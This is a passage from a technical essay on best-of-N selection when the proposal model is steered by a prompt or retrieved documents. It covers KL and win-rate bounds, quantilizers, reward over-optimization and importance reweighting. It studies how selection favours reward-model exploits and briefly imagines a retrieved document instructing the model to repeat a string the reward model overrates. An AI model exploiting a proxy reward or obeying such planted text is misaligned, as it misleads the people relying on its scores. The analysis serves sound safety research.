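A developer who has already run the system can estimate KL(q_N‖p) from the returned responses instead of bounding it. The steered model computed log q(y) when it generated each response. Running the same text through the unsteered model after the bare query, and summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, gives log p(y). This takes one forward pass per response and no new generation. The average of log q(y) − log p(y) over returned responses estimates the second term of the identity, and either the usual formula or the estimator that Beirami and colleagues proposed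 gives the first. In the example, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.47 nats across returned responses, so a hundred of them would give the average a standard error of about 0.05 nats. The estimate will be noisier for long responses.

The average has to be over the responses that best-of-N returned. Averaging over all N candidates estimates KL(q‖p), which gives 0.82 instead of 3.57 in the example.

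Two standard noise-reduction methods fail for the same reason, but the failure is harder to notice. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) writes the KL between a steered model and its reference as a sum of per-token divergences, each with an exact formula, averaged over the text the steered model has written so far. This is correct for KL(q‖p), but it gives the wrong result on selected responses because the next token in a selected response is no longer a draw from q. If the answers in the example were single tokens, the exact per-token formula would return 0.82 again, even if it were applied only to selected answers.

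The other trick comes from reinforcement learning, where the model that generates text often differs slightly from the one being trained. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends averaging ρ − 1 − log ρ, with ρ = p/q, when the full token distributions are unavailable. The ρ − 1 term averages to zero over draws from q, so it adds no bias. Over draws from q_16 it averages −0.97, which makes the estimate 2.60 instead of the correct 3.57. The plain average of −log ρ is safer because it omits this term.

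The KL can be infinite if the safety tests sampled from p with *top-p truncation*, which keeps only the likeliest tokens at each step, enough to cover a set share of the probability such as 95%. A steered response may then contain a token that the tested system could never have written, which makes p(y) zero. *TempQuant* (2026), which tunes the sampling settings of a compressed model to match the original, keeps its divergences finite by mixing a uniform distribution into each model with a weight of one in ten thousand. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that gives an excluded token a probability of about one in a billion, so a single such token can add 21 nats. This works for training, but here the mixing weight would largely determine the KL. It seems better to report what share of returned responses contain an excluded token, and to give the KL from the untruncated p separately.

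Even then, the two log-probabilities must match how the system sampled. Truncation at 95% raises the probability of each surviving token by up to 5%, or 0.05 nats, which can add up to 10 nats over a 200-token response. Temperature is a worse problem because a response's total log-probability isn't enough to correct for it afterwards. As *Surprise Masking* (2026) points out, rescaling to another temperature requires the full token distribution at every step.

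A closed interface may make the calculation impossible. Many uses of best-of-N need only text from the model, but computing log p(y) requires the provider to score a response that was written under a different prompt. An interface that reports probabilities only for the tokens it generates gives q but not p.

A lower bound on the KL divergence is still possible. By the data processing inequality, anyone who can sample from both systems can get one by counting how many responses from each fall into a given category. In the example, 1% of answers from p score above 0.5, compared with 99.7% of those from best-of-16 under steering. This comparison shows that KL(q_16‖p) is at least 4.56 nats, which refutes the figure of 2.65. But a lower bound can't certify that an output is close to p, which a safety case would need.

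### Win rates against different opponents

Win rates also change with the baseline, but they are easier to handle. Beirami and colleagues proved that any policy's win rate against p is the average share of p's responses that a response from the policy outscores, with ties counting half. The policy doesn't have to come from p, so the result covers q_N.

These are the win rates for the same answers, the ones best-of-16 returns from the steered model, measured by the proxy reward and by the true reward.

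| Opponent | Win rate by proxy reward | Win rate by true reward |
|---|---|---|
| One response from q | 0.862 | 0.723 |
| One response from p | 0.994 | 0.846 |
| Best-of-16 from p | 0.934 | 0.787 |

At N = 16, the win rate against p exceeds the N/(N+1) ceiling of 0.941. This is possible because the ceiling applies only to an opponent drawn from q, and a draw from p is much weaker here, since it is A 99% of the time.

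The 0.994 depends on both the prompt and best-of-N. One steered answer without selection beats p with probability 0.650, and best-of-16 without steering does so with probability 0.570. The prompt makes good answers common enough for best-of-16 to select one. For a developer deciding whether to add the prompt to a system that already uses best-of-16, the relevant comparison is with best-of-16 from p, which the steered version beats with probability 0.934.

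All three win rates drop when measured by true reward. H makes up 15% of the returned answers, and by true reward it loses to everything except another H. This lowers the win rate against p from 0.994 to 0.846.

The win rate against p is limited, but the limit depends on the ratio R between the models. Since q_N(E) is at most N·R·p(E), steering and selection can at best put all the probability on the top 1/(N·R) of p's responses, so the win rate is at most 1 − 1/(2NR). In the example this limit is 0.9997, which barely restricts the win rate.

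A floor needs the ratio the other way up. Let L be the largest value of p/q. A fresh response from p beats the selected one at most L times as often as a fresh response from q does. Here L is 1.43 and the selected answer loses to q 13.8% of the time, so it loses to p at most 19.8% of the time. (It actually loses 0.6% of the time.)

The same factor L appears in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, which bounds how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy in true win rate. The paper allows win rate to be measured against a model other than the one being sampled, because popular benchmarks compare every system with one fixed strong model, such as GPT-4. In that case, the part of the bound that covers reward-model errors grows by a factor of L. The paper leaves open whether that factor is necessary. It also measures those errors on pairs of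 responses from the model being sampled, so a developer who steers would have to check the reward model on steered text.

If steering makes good answers rare, L is large and there is no useful floor. For example, best-of-16 from the small draft model described earlier beats a single answer from that model 57% of the time, which is an improvement over its own baseline, but it beats a single answer from the large model only 12% of the time. Matching one sample from the large model would take 230 samples from the draft model, which undermines the case for using the draft model to save compute.

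Drawing even one candidate from p guards against this. The selected response then scores at least as high as that candidate, so its win rate against a fresh response from p can't fall below one half. With k unsteered candidates and no ties, the win rate is at least k/(k+1). This protects only the proxy win rate and does not exclude H.

### Quantilizers have the same dependence

Quantilizers, which pick at random among the better actions of a trusted distribution, had a similar guarantee before best-of-N became common with language models. Jessica Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the main theorem. If an agent picks from the top 10% of a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, its expected cost is at most 10 times that of sampling from the whole distribution. For the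 top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

Quantilizers are appealing because they limit expected harm without anyone having to know how harmful each action is. The agent is at most ten times as likely as the base distribution to take any given action, so its expected harm is at most ten times as large, provided harm is never negative. The same reasoning applies to best-of-N, with N in place of ten. Quantilizers achieve the highest expected utility possible under such a cap on action probabilities.

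*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* in effect rediscovers the quantilizer. It maximizes proxy reward under a penalty for making responses more than M times as likely as they are under the reference model. The resulting policy samples from the top 1/M of the reference model's responses. In practice, one draws N responses and returns a random one from the best N/M. No response becomes more than M times as likely, however large N gets, whereas under best-of-N that limit grows with N.

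In the example, best-of-1,000 from q returns H almost every time, while picking from the top sixteenth of q returns it 16% of the time at any N. That is an improvement, but the cap on H's probability is relative to q. The same rule applied to p would return H 0.16% of the time. The hundredfold difference comes from steering, which made H more likely before the cautious selection rule was applied.

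In MIRI's example, a quantilizer told to reduce cancer rates is unlikely to do so by increasing some other fatal illness, because that plan is very improbable under the base distribution. Anything that makes the plan more probable weakens the protection by the same factor. MIRI concedes that the method depends strongly on how one specifies the base distribution. It also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Best-of-N has the same problem, because a cap of 16 on each reply becomes 16 to the tenth power, about a trillion, for a harm that depends on a particular combination of ten replies.

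### Which baseline is the right one?

There is a good case for using q as the baseline. People steer a model because they want it to behave differently, so distance from p is partly a measure of success. Of the 4.84 nats in the example, G accounts for 3.77 and H for only 1.08. A developer who limited the distance from p to 2 nats would mostly be forbidding good answers. p may also deserve no special trust. If the system prompt is what makes a model refuse dangerous requests, the developer should not want it to stay close to the unprompted model. On this view, the prompted model is the product, and the bounds from q describe what selection does to it.

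The argument for using p as the baseline is that the evidence of safety may come from testing p. Suppose the only evidence that a system rarely returns H is that testers found it at most once in ten thousand answers from p. For plain best-of-16, that supports a limit of 0.16% on the probability of returning H. With steering, it supports a limit of 16%, and only if someone has established that R is 100. KL(q_16‖q) doesn't help, because it would be the same if the prompt had put a far more harmful answer in H's place. Beirami and colleagues suggest that a KL bound could reassure a risk-management team, but this assumes that the reference policy is safe, and here the reference policy is q, which nobody has tested.

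Even the correct KL is a weak safety guarantee for a rare harm, because a KL of 4.84 nats from p is compatible with returning H almost 60% of the time. The bound N·R·p(H) is much stronger when R is known.

In practice, the dispute depends on how easily a developer can gather evidence about q. A fixed system prompt makes this easy. Getting at least one H with 95% probability takes 300 answers from the steered model, compared with about 30,000 from p. A company that can retest has little reason to argue from p.

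When customers' prompts or retrieved documents change q after testing, the developer can still compute log(q/p) for each response as the system returns it, and hold back those that steering made much more likely. In the example, though, q/p is 100 for H and 30 for G, so a threshold low enough to leave a margin for catching exploits would also block most of the good answers the prompt was meant to produce.

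## Over-optimizing the reward from a steered proposal

A small distance from a trusted model and a high win rate by proxy reward are both compatible with bad answers. A bound on true reward needs some assumption about how wrong the reward model is. Huang and colleagues prove the main result of this kind. They bound the *regret* of best-of-N, which is the average true reward of a comparison policy minus that of best-of-N. For rewards between 0 and 1,

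regret ≲ C log(1/ε)/N + √(N ε²)

once N is larger than some multiple of C log(1/ε). The symbol ≲ hides a constant factor.

Here ε² is the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward over responses from p, the model that supplies the draws. C is the *coverage coefficient*, the average of c(y)/p(y) over responses y from the comparison policy c. If the comparison policy always gives the same answer, C is one divided by the model's probability of giving that answer.

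The coverage term shrinks as N grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response as good as the comparison policy's. The error term grows because selection favors responses the reward model overrates. Best-of-N makes any response at most N times as likely, so the mean of (p_N/p)² under p is at most N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the returned responses is at most √(N ε²).

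The two terms balance when N is about (C log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3), which leaves a regret of about (C ε² log(1/ε))^(1/3). Huang and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best one can say about best-of-N:

- For any selection method, some pair of true and proxy rewards with the given error leaves a regret of at least ¼√(C ε²).
- For best-of-N, there are problems with good coverage where the regret really does grow as √(N ε²).
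- Whatever N the developer picks, some problem leaves best-of-N with a regret of about ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.01 that is 0.046, while the limit for all methods scales as ε itself.

Best-of-N does better under *uniform coverage*, which bounds the largest value of c/p, not just its average. If C∞ is that largest value, the coverage term falls as exp(−N/C∞). The best N is then about C∞ log(1/ε), and the regret is within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound for any method. C∞ can be exponentially larger than C, but the two are equal when the comparison policy always gives the same answer.

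### Putting the steered model into the bound

The theorems hold for any sampled model, so q can replace p. But C and ε² depend on which model is sampled, and steering changes both. The table gives their values for the three-answer example, with "always answer G" as the comparison policy.

| | Draws from p | Draws from q |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage coefficient C | 100 | 3.3 |
| Mean squared reward error ε² | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
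| Product C ε² | 0.01 | 0.033 |
| C∞ log(1/ε) | 460 | 8 |
| Actual best N | about 390 | 8 |

The theory gives the best N only up to a constant, so the close match in the last two rows is partly luck, but the large drop is not.

The product C ε² is more informative than either factor alone. In this example, it equals the number of exploits per good answer. The best guarantee any method can achieve scales with the square root of this product, so steering worsens this guarantee by a factor of 1.8, even though it improves coverage.

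### The true-reward curves

The three outcome probabilities give best-of-N an average true reward of (1 − h)^N − ½a^N, where a and h are the probabilities of A and H.

| N | True reward, draws from p | True reward, draws from q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.645 |
| 4 | 0.519 | 0.847 |
| 8 | 0.538 | 0.897 |
| 16 | 0.573 | 0.850 |
| 40 | 0.663 | 0.669 |
| 64 | 0.733 | 0.526 |
| 256 | 0.938 | 0.076 |
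| 390 | 0.952 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.000 |

Steering helps at every N up to 40 and hurts at every larger N. When there are few samples, the main difficulty is finding a good answer, and the prompt makes that easier. A large pool nearly always contains a good answer, so the result depends on whether it also contains an exploit.

A developer who tuned N on the unsteered model would choose about 390. Adding the prompt afterwards would cut true reward from 0.952 to 0.020. The developer could not detect this drop from the proxy reward, because it rises. Nor could they detect it with a KL budget if they computed KL from the usual formula, which gives 5.0 nats at N = 390 for both models.

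### When steering helps at large N

The damage comes from H becoming a hundred times as likely. In the next table, G has probability 0.30 under every prompt, and only the probability of H varies.

| Draws from | Best N | True reward at best N | True reward at N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, no prompt | about 390 | 0.952 | 0.938 |
| Prompt, H 100 times as likely | 8 | 0.897 | 0.076 |
| Prompt, H 10 times as likely | 15 | 0.983 | 0.774 |
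| Prompt, H a tenth as likely | 27 | 0.9997 | 0.997 |

If the prompt instead makes exploits rarer, steering helps at every N. The prompt that makes H ten times as likely improves the peak true reward, because it raises G by more than it raises H, but it still does harm at N = 256. The peak true reward depends mostly on the number of exploits per good answer, while true reward at large N depends almost entirely on how common exploits are.

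The best N falls under all three prompts, even the purely beneficial one, so a lower best N is not a sign that a prompt has made the reward model easier to exploit.

Which case is typical is an empirical question, but it is worrying that developers often choose prompts by the proxy reward they produce. Because H scores at least as high as G, this method does not favor prompts that yield good answers over prompts that yield exploits. The production prompt that Wahi described, which added vocabulary the automated judge rewarded, looks like an example of this.

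### Reward error measured on the wrong model

Developers normally fit a reward model to ratings of the unsteered model's responses, a practice Huang and colleagues describe as standard. This makes a small ε² plausible under p but gives no reason to expect one under q. Mroueh explains the fall in true reward by assuming that the reward model overestimates more as outputs drift away from those of the model whose responses it was trained on. Steering causes this drift.

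The largest ratio between the models limits how much worse the error can get. The mean squared error under q is the average of (q/p) times the squared error under p, so

ε² under q ≤ R × ε² under p

where R is again the largest value of q/p. The example meets this limit exactly. Similarly, C can grow by at most a factor of L, the largest value of p/q, though in the example it falls.

For long responses R is usually too large to be useful. If no error exceeds 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives an alternative:

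ε² under q ≤ √(average of (q/p)² under p) × ε under p

The average in this bound is one plus the chi-squared divergence of q from p. In the example, the average is 10.5, which gives a limit of 0.032, about three times the true value.

Both limits require an accurate estimate of ε under p, which is hard to get when errors are rare. If the rated responses from p contain no H, the measured error is zero, and so is any multiple of it. A developer who can obtain true ratings should collect them for steered responses.

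### Tails

Huang and colleagues' theorem assumes that rewards fall within a fixed range. Mroueh points out that most reward models have no such range because they end in a linear layer that can output any number. For these models, the important property is how quickly extreme scores become rare.

The limit of σ√(2·KL) on the gain in average score requires normal or lighter tails. Mroueh also proves a version for sub-gamma tails, which lie between normal and exponential ones. This version adds a term proportional to KL, which allows larger gains when high scores are less rare. To extend the limit from proxy to true reward, Mroueh adds twice the reward model's largest error times the total variation distance. In the example at N = 16, this addition is 1.56, which exceeds the whole range of the true reward, so the resulting limit rules out no possible gain.

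If the error has a heavy tail, limiting KL may not help at all. A variable has a *heavy* tail if its chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the proxy reward has a heavy tail, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL from the baseline. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies gain almost no true reward.

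For example, suppose that a response scores above t with probability 1/t³, so only one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that raises that proportion to one in a thousand, and otherwise leaves the distribution alone, increases the average score by about 1.5 points, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats from the original distribution. A policy that instead raises the proportion scoring above a million to one in a million also gains about 1.5 points, but its KL divergence is only 0.00003 nats.

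Best-of-N can't produce every policy of this kind, but a second result from Kwa and colleagues is closer to best-of-N. They write the proxy reward as true reward plus an error, assume the error is independent of true reward, and keep only responses that score above a threshold, as best-of-N in effect does when N is large. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of true reward, raising the threshold eventually brings average true reward back to its baseline, because nearly all the top scores are due to error. If the error's tail is light enough and true reward has no upper limit, average true reward grows without bound as the threshold rises.

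Independence is a strong assumption. H's error is bounded, but best-of-N still ends up far below its starting point because the response with the largest error is also the worst. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, so they think this sort of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a decline.

Steering cannot break the assumption that scores lie in a fixed range, because that range holds for every response. If R is finite, steering raises the probability of any extreme score by at most a factor of R, so a light tail stays light, although σ may grow. But steering can break the independence assumption. A prompt that asks for confident, polished answers can make the reward model's errors fall mostly on wrong answers, even if they were spread evenly before.

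Kwa and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the tail of the reward distribution depends on what generates the text. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat and 30,000 strings of random tokens. The scores for the responses looked roughly normal. The scores for the random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but tests were inconclusive about whether it was heavy in the technical sense. Switching to random tokens changes the text far more than any ordinary prompt would, so this is weak evidence about steering.

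They also searched for token strings that Starling scores highly. The best string scored only about two points above the average, and it was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from Llama. This improbability is what makes the result reassuring, but steering can remove it. If a retrieved document contained the string and an instruction to repeat it, the string could be common under q.

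### InferenceTimePessimism

Three remedies for over-optimization have some theory behind them. Huang and colleagues propose *InferenceTimePessimism*, which separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. The developer chooses a penalty strength β, and the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw N responses from the model and score them.
2. Find the cutoff τ at which max(score − τ, 0), averaged over the N responses, equals β.
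3. Give every response the weight max(score − τ, 0)/β, so that anything below the cutoff gets zero.
4. Draw responses one at a time, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. Return the first one accepted, or one further draw if N attempts all fail.

The output of InferenceTimePessimism approximates the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty of strength β. Once N is large enough, its regret is at most about √(C ε²) + βC + ε²/β. This bound does not depend on N, so drawing more samples cannot push performance below the guarantee. Setting β to √(ε²/C) reduces the bound to a multiple of √(C ε²), which matches the limit for all methods. On GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism avoided the decline in accuracy that plain best-of-N showed at large N.

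The protection against large N still holds when the proposal is steered. With β set by this rule in the example, the policy never returns A, and it returns G and H in the same proportions as the model does. That gives a true reward of 0.990 from p and 0.968 from q, compared with 0.076 for best-of-256 from q. The method also needs fewer draws with the prompt, because it accepts about one draw in three from q and one in 99 from p.

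But the prompt raises the share of exploits in the output from 1% to 3%, because the penalty, like a quantilizer's cap, is relative to q.

β has to change too. The rule gives 0.001 for p and 0.055 for q, because it depends on C and ε². The old value does no damage if H and G score almost exactly the same, but suppose H scores 1.05. With β = 0.001, the policy returns H 1.5% of the time from p and 52% of the time from q. Resetting β to 0.055 brings the latter down to 4%. Developers rarely know C or ε², so in practice they would have to tune β on steered responses with true ratings.

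### Smoothing the choice

The 2026 version of *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* bounds the regret of soft best-of-N. The method's preference for high scores strengthens with a parameter λ, the inverse temperature, and plain best-of-N is the limit of infinite λ. The regret is at most

√ε_λ (√C_proxy + √C_true) + √(2 log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/N)) + (log C_true)/λ

C_true is one over the model's probability of giving a response with the highest true reward, and C_proxy is the same for proxy reward. The *tilted error* ε_λ is the mean squared error at λ = 0 and rises with λ toward the largest squared error on any response. A small λ limits the influence of rare, large errors, but a large λ makes better use of the reward model where it is right.

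This bound doesn't grow with N, even for plain best-of-N, but in exchange it depends on the reward model's worst error anywhere. With the raw rewards of the example, that error is about 1 under both p and q. Steering reduces C_true from 100 to 3.3, and it reduces C_proxy from 10,000 to 100 because H is now easier to find. At N = 256, the bound for plain best-of-N therefore drops from more than 110 to less than 13, while the actual regret rises from 0.06 to 0.92. Since regret can't exceed 1 here, the bound is uninformative in both cases, and its improvement under steering is misleading.

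The 2026 version also assumes *calibrated* rewards, in which a response's score is its chance of beating a fresh response from the sampled model. Calibration makes sense because a reward model that ranks every response correctly on a distorted scale doesn't harm best-of-N. Such a model has zero calibrated error, though its raw squared error may be large. The 2025 workshop version of *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* proves the same kind of bound for raw bounded rewards, so the regret result doesn't depend on this assumption.

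Steering makes the old calibration wrong, because a response that beats 99% of answers from p may beat far fewer from q. The experiments in the 2026 version used 256 responses per query to calibrate each reward model. A developer would have to repeat the calibration with the prompt in place, and again for each new set of retrieved documents.

Recalibrating without changing λ can also make things worse. Calibrated against p, G and H have nearly equal scores of 0.995 and 1.000. Calibrated against q, H scores 0.995 but G scores only 0.84, because G is common under q and so beats a smaller share of the other draws. With λ = 10 and a very large number of draws from q, soft best-of-N returns H 3% of the time using the scores calibrated against p and 13% of the time using those calibrated against q.

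### Tuning N against hacking

Khalaf and colleagues look for the best N directly. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores, which could come from a stronger but more expensive judge. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles u between 0 and 1 and records the true reward r(u) at each percentile. The percentile of the response that best-of-N returns has density N u^(N−1), so average true reward stops rising where

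∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0

HedgeTune solves this equation numerically and rounds N to a whole number. For soft best-of-N with a fixed number of draws, it instead searches for the λ at which true reward and proxy percentile have zero covariance among the returned responses.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on responses from Pythia, a 1.4-billion-parameter model. In one experiment, they distorted only the top 5% of proxy scores. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ achieved about 10% higher true reward than plain best-of-N. In another, they trained small reward models on preferences with a quarter of the labels corrupted. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the right setting was not to select at all.

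The equation still holds under steering, but its solution changes because percentiles are relative to the model that wrote the responses, and r(u) changes with them. In the example, HedgeTune gives a recommended N of about 390 with exact data from p and 8 with exact data from q. Calibration is easier on the steered model here. If a sample from p contains no H, HedgeTune will indicate that more draws always help. A sample of 1,000 responses from q contains about ten exploits, and even if their measured frequency were off by 30% in either direction, the recommended N would still be between 7 and 9.

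HedgeTune also relies on the theorem that the true-reward curve turns at most once, which Khalaf and colleagues state too broadly, for any bounded true reward. If exploits outscore good answers but a few excellent answers outscore the exploits, true reward can rise, fall and rise again as N grows. The curve turns at most once if r(u) does, as in the three-answer example. In a real model, many responses share roughly the same score, and steering changes the mix of right and wrong answers among them, so it could add a turn.

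Retrieval is harder to handle because q changes with every query, while N stays the same. Suppose that half of all queries retrieve documents that affect the model as the prompt does in the example, and the other half retrieve nothing that affects it. The best single N is then 10, which gives an average true reward of 0.72. If the developer could choose a separate N for each kind of query, the average would be 0.92.

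## Reweighting steered samples and why the weights degenerate

A developer who can compute both p(y) and q(y) can weight each steered sample by p(y)/q(y), the probability that the unsteered model would write it divided by the probability that the steered model would. This is *importance sampling*, a standard method for learning about one distribution from samples of another. In principle it restores every guarantee about p, but in practice it breaks down for responses of ordinary length unless the steering is very mild.

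### The identity and the weights

For any function f of a response,

average of f under p = average of f × (p/q) under q

because multiplying q(y) by p(y)/q(y) gives p(y). The ratio w = p/q is the *importance weight*. The identity requires q to give some probability to every response that p can produce. A steered model that samples with top-p truncation usually violates this, and no weight can bring back a response that q never writes.

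Given M draws from q, the plain estimate is the average of f × w. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, also study a *self-normalized* estimate, which divides the weighted sum by the total weight instead of by M. Choosing a response to return requires self-normalized weights, because the probabilities of returning each draw must add up to one.

Self-normalizing introduces a bias toward q, which shrinks in proportion to 1/M, as Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, note. With a single draw, the weight cancels and the output is just a sample from q. In the three-answer example, picking one of M steered draws at random according to weight returns the exploit H this often:

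| Draws from q | Probability of returning H |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.16% |
| 4 | 0.026% |
| 16 | 0.011% |
| Unsteered model p | 0.010% |

The usual measure of how much a weighted sample is worth is the *effective sample size*, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). It equals M when all the weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single draw holds all the weight. As M grows, the effective fraction of the sample approaches

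1 / (average of w² under q) = 1 / (1 + χ²(p‖q))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, here averaged over q. In the example, the weights are 1.43 for A, 0.033 for G and 0.01 for H. Their mean square is 1.42, so the effective fraction is 70%, and a hundred steered draws are worth about 70 from p.

### Imitating best-of-N from the unsteered model

Best-of-N depends on the sampled model only through the distribution of its scores, which weighted draws can estimate. The developer samples M responses from the steered model and uses them to imitate N draws from p.

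1. Draw M responses from q, score them and compute their weights.
2. Sort them by score and divide each weight by the total.
3. For each response y, let C(y) be the total weight of the responses that score at most as high as y, and C⁻(y) the total for those that score strictly lower.
4. Return y with probability C(y)^N − C⁻(y)^N, grouping identical responses together.

This is the earlier rule for best-of-N, with a weighted estimate replacing the true distribution function. Suppose 100 draws from q contain 69 A's, 30 G's and one H. After weighting, A has 98.99% of the total weight, G has 1% and H has 0.01%, which match their probabilities under p. With N = 16, the procedure returns A 85% of the time, G 15% and H 0.16%.

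Those figures match best-of-16 from p, so the KL and win-rate bounds apply to the reference model again, as does any safety evidence gathered on it. But plain best-of-16 from q returned G 85% of the time. Reweighting removes good answers along with the exploits, and average true reward drops from 0.850 to 0.573. The weights cancel every difference between q and p, whether or not the developer wanted it, so a system prompt that makes the model polite, or makes it refuse dangerous requests, loses its effect on the output.

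What can remain is a saving in computation. With the same 100 steered draws, the developer can set N higher than 100:

| Use of 100 draws | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Best-of-100 from q | 0.366 |
| Best-of-100 from p | 0.809 |
| Draws from q reweighted to imitate best-of-390 from p | about 0.95 |

This works because G appears thirty times as often with the prompt, and the imitation depends on measuring G. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* gives the variance formula for language models. By that formula, one steered draw is as informative as about 42 unsteered ones for estimating the probability of G under p. The effective sample size doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on the quantity being estimated. The guarantees are then those of best-of-390, under which a harmful response can become up to 390 times as likely as under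 p.

### The weight of a whole response

A and G stand for entire answers, but a language model writes an answer token by token. The answer's weight is the product of the ratios p/q for all its tokens, so small differences between p and q compound.

Suppose the log-ratio at each token has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 20%. Over 400 independent tokens, the variances add up to 400 × 0.04 = 16, so the log-weight of the response is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 4. The weights must average 1 under q, so the mean log-weight is −8, and KL(p‖q) is 8 nats. The average squared weight is e^16, so the effective fraction is e^−16, or about one in nine million. Each token's weights alone have an effective fraction of 96%, but these fractions multiply over the 400 tokens, which produces the tiny overall fraction known as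 *weight degeneracy*.

The typical steered response has a weight of 0.0003, and the average is 1 only because rare responses have very large weights. Three quarters of responses sampled from p have weights above 200, but 16 draws from q have a 99% chance of containing no response with a weight that high. The procedure must then return a response with a weight of 200 or less, and such responses make up only a quarter of samples from p.

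In real text, the variance can be smaller or larger than this calculation gives. A prompt that changes only the opening words adds little variance at later tokens, whereas one that changes something persistent, such as the tone, makes the token ratios correlated and can make the variance much larger. Assuming normally distributed log-ratios may also understate how much the weights degenerate. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured token ratios during the training of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, where the ratios correct for text sampled from an out-of-date copy of the model. The effective fraction fell below one half when the mean log-ratio reached −0.15 nats per token. With normally distributed log-ratios, that would not have happened until the mean reached −0.35.

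### How many samples are enough

The variance formula equates nine million steered draws with a single draw from p. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this is too pessimistic, because the variance can be dominated by events so rare that they hardly affect a typical estimate. They prove that the number of samples needed is roughly exp(KL(p‖q)), which is e^8 here, or about 3,000. With far fewer samples, even the estimate of the constant 1 is likely to be badly wrong.

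Earlier sections dealt with KL(q‖p), which is small when q stays within the range of what p writes, but KL(p‖q) can be infinite even then. For example, a prompt that restricts the model to a tenth of its usual responses has a KL(q‖p) of only 2.3 nats, yet its KL(p‖q) is infinite because the steered model never writes the other nine tenths.

Even 3,000 samples may also be too few. The theorem locates the threshold only to within a factor set by the spread of the log-weights. With a spread of 4, the range from one spread below to one spread above is 55 to 163,000 samples. Half of p's responses have weights above 2,981, and 3,000 draws from q have less than a 10% chance of including any of them.

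Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, show that as the problem grows harder, the plain estimate converges if and only if the weight of a response drawn from p, divided by the number of samples, goes to zero in probability. In the 400-token case, one response in six from p has a weight above 163,000, and about one in 44 has a weight above nine million. They also show that when log-weights have an unbounded spread, as normal ones do, the sample size must exceed exp(KL) by a factor whose logarithm is much larger than the spread. The millions of samples suggested by the variance are therefore closer to a workable budget here than the 3,000. The KL grows with response length and the spread only with its square root, so longer responses have a threshold that is sharper in relative terms but takes more samples to reach.

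### Why a failed estimate can look precise

A developer would normally check an estimate by computing its standard error from the same draws. With 100 steered responses of 400 tokens, a typical run gives an average weight of about 0.10 with an estimated standard error of about 0.06, although the true average is 1. The standard error looks small because the sample is missing the high-weight draws that would have increased it and corrected the average.

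Chatterjee and Diaconis demonstrate this by using 100 flips of a fair coin to study a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. This case has nearly the same KL and spread as the 400-token response. The estimated standard deviation stays fairly low up to a million samples, even where the actual error is large. They also prove that for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimate will probably pass the variance test, however far apart the two distributions are. The sample size in the proof is astronomically large, so the theorem mainly shows that the test is unsound in principle.

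An effective sample size computed from the draws has a similar limitation. It can never be less than 1, so 16 draws always appear to have an effective fraction of at least 6%. In the typical run of 100 draws, it would be about 2.5, which suggests a fraction of 2.5% when the actual fraction is one in nine million.

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose averaging the largest weight's share of the total weight over repeated runs, and accepting the estimate only if the average is below a threshold such as 1%. In the typical run, the largest weight holds about 60% of the total.

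The *Pareto-k diagnostic* uses more of the tail. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest weights. Its shape parameter k measures how heavy the tail is, and the distribution has infinite variance when k is above 0.5. For S draws, they advise distrusting the estimate when k exceeds 1 − 1/log₁₀ S or 0.7, whichever is lower. This threshold is 0.5 at 100 draws and reaches 0.7 at about 2,000.

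The diagnostic k is useful because it describes how the weights behave at the sample size one has. Log-normal weights have finite variance, so they would pass a theoretical check. But in the 400-token example, the largest weights among 100 draws grow as they would in a distribution with k well above 1, and k would still be around 1 with a million draws. The diagnostic would correctly reject the weights at both sample sizes. It is of little use for a single run of best-of-16, because the rule for choosing the tail leaves only three weights to fit.

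No diagnostic based on the weights of the draws can detect a kind of response that never appears among them. Suppose p refuses a request half the time and the prompt reduces this to one in a million. A thousand steered draws will almost certainly contain no refusals, and if the prompt changed nothing else, every weight will be 0.5. The effective sample size is a perfect 1,000, and the self-normalized estimate of p's refusal rate is zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample of this form to their own test. Language model probabilities are already normalized, so a simple extra check is whether the raw weights average 1. Here they average 0.5 because the draws miss half of p, but self-normalizing discards this evidence.

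### The same collapse in weather forecasting

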